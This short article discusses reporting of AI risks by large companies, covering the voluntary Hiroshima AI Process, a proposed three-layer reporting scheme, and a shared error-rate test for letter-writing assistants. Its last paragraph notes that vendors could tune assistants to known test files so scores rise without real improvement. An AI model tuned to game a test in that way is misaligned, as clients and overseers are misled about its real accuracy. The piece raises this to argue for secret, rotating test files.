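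The existing international scheme for AI reports, the Hiroshima AI Process, is voluntary, and nobody verifies what companies submit. Only 24 organisations took part in its first round. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, asks more precise questions, but a company could still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

Saeri and colleagues propose three layers of reporting. Every large company would report on a few widely shared risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Companies in vulnerable sectors would add the risks of their sector, and companies that build or deploy AI would add the risks of doing so. For example, a large bank would report on cyberattacks, AI fraud and, if it uses AI agents, what could happen when they interact. Each company would also state which safeguard addresses which risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 describe some safeguard, but they rarely say which risk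 it addresses.

For an assistant that writes letters, the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon as a standard unit might be the share of letters with a false figure. Every vendor would test its assistant on the same client files, and a firm's partners could compare the results before buying. The scheme's organisers would have to regularly replace the files and keep the new ones secret until the test. Otherwise vendors would tune their assistants to the files, and the published error rates would fall without the letters getting any better.
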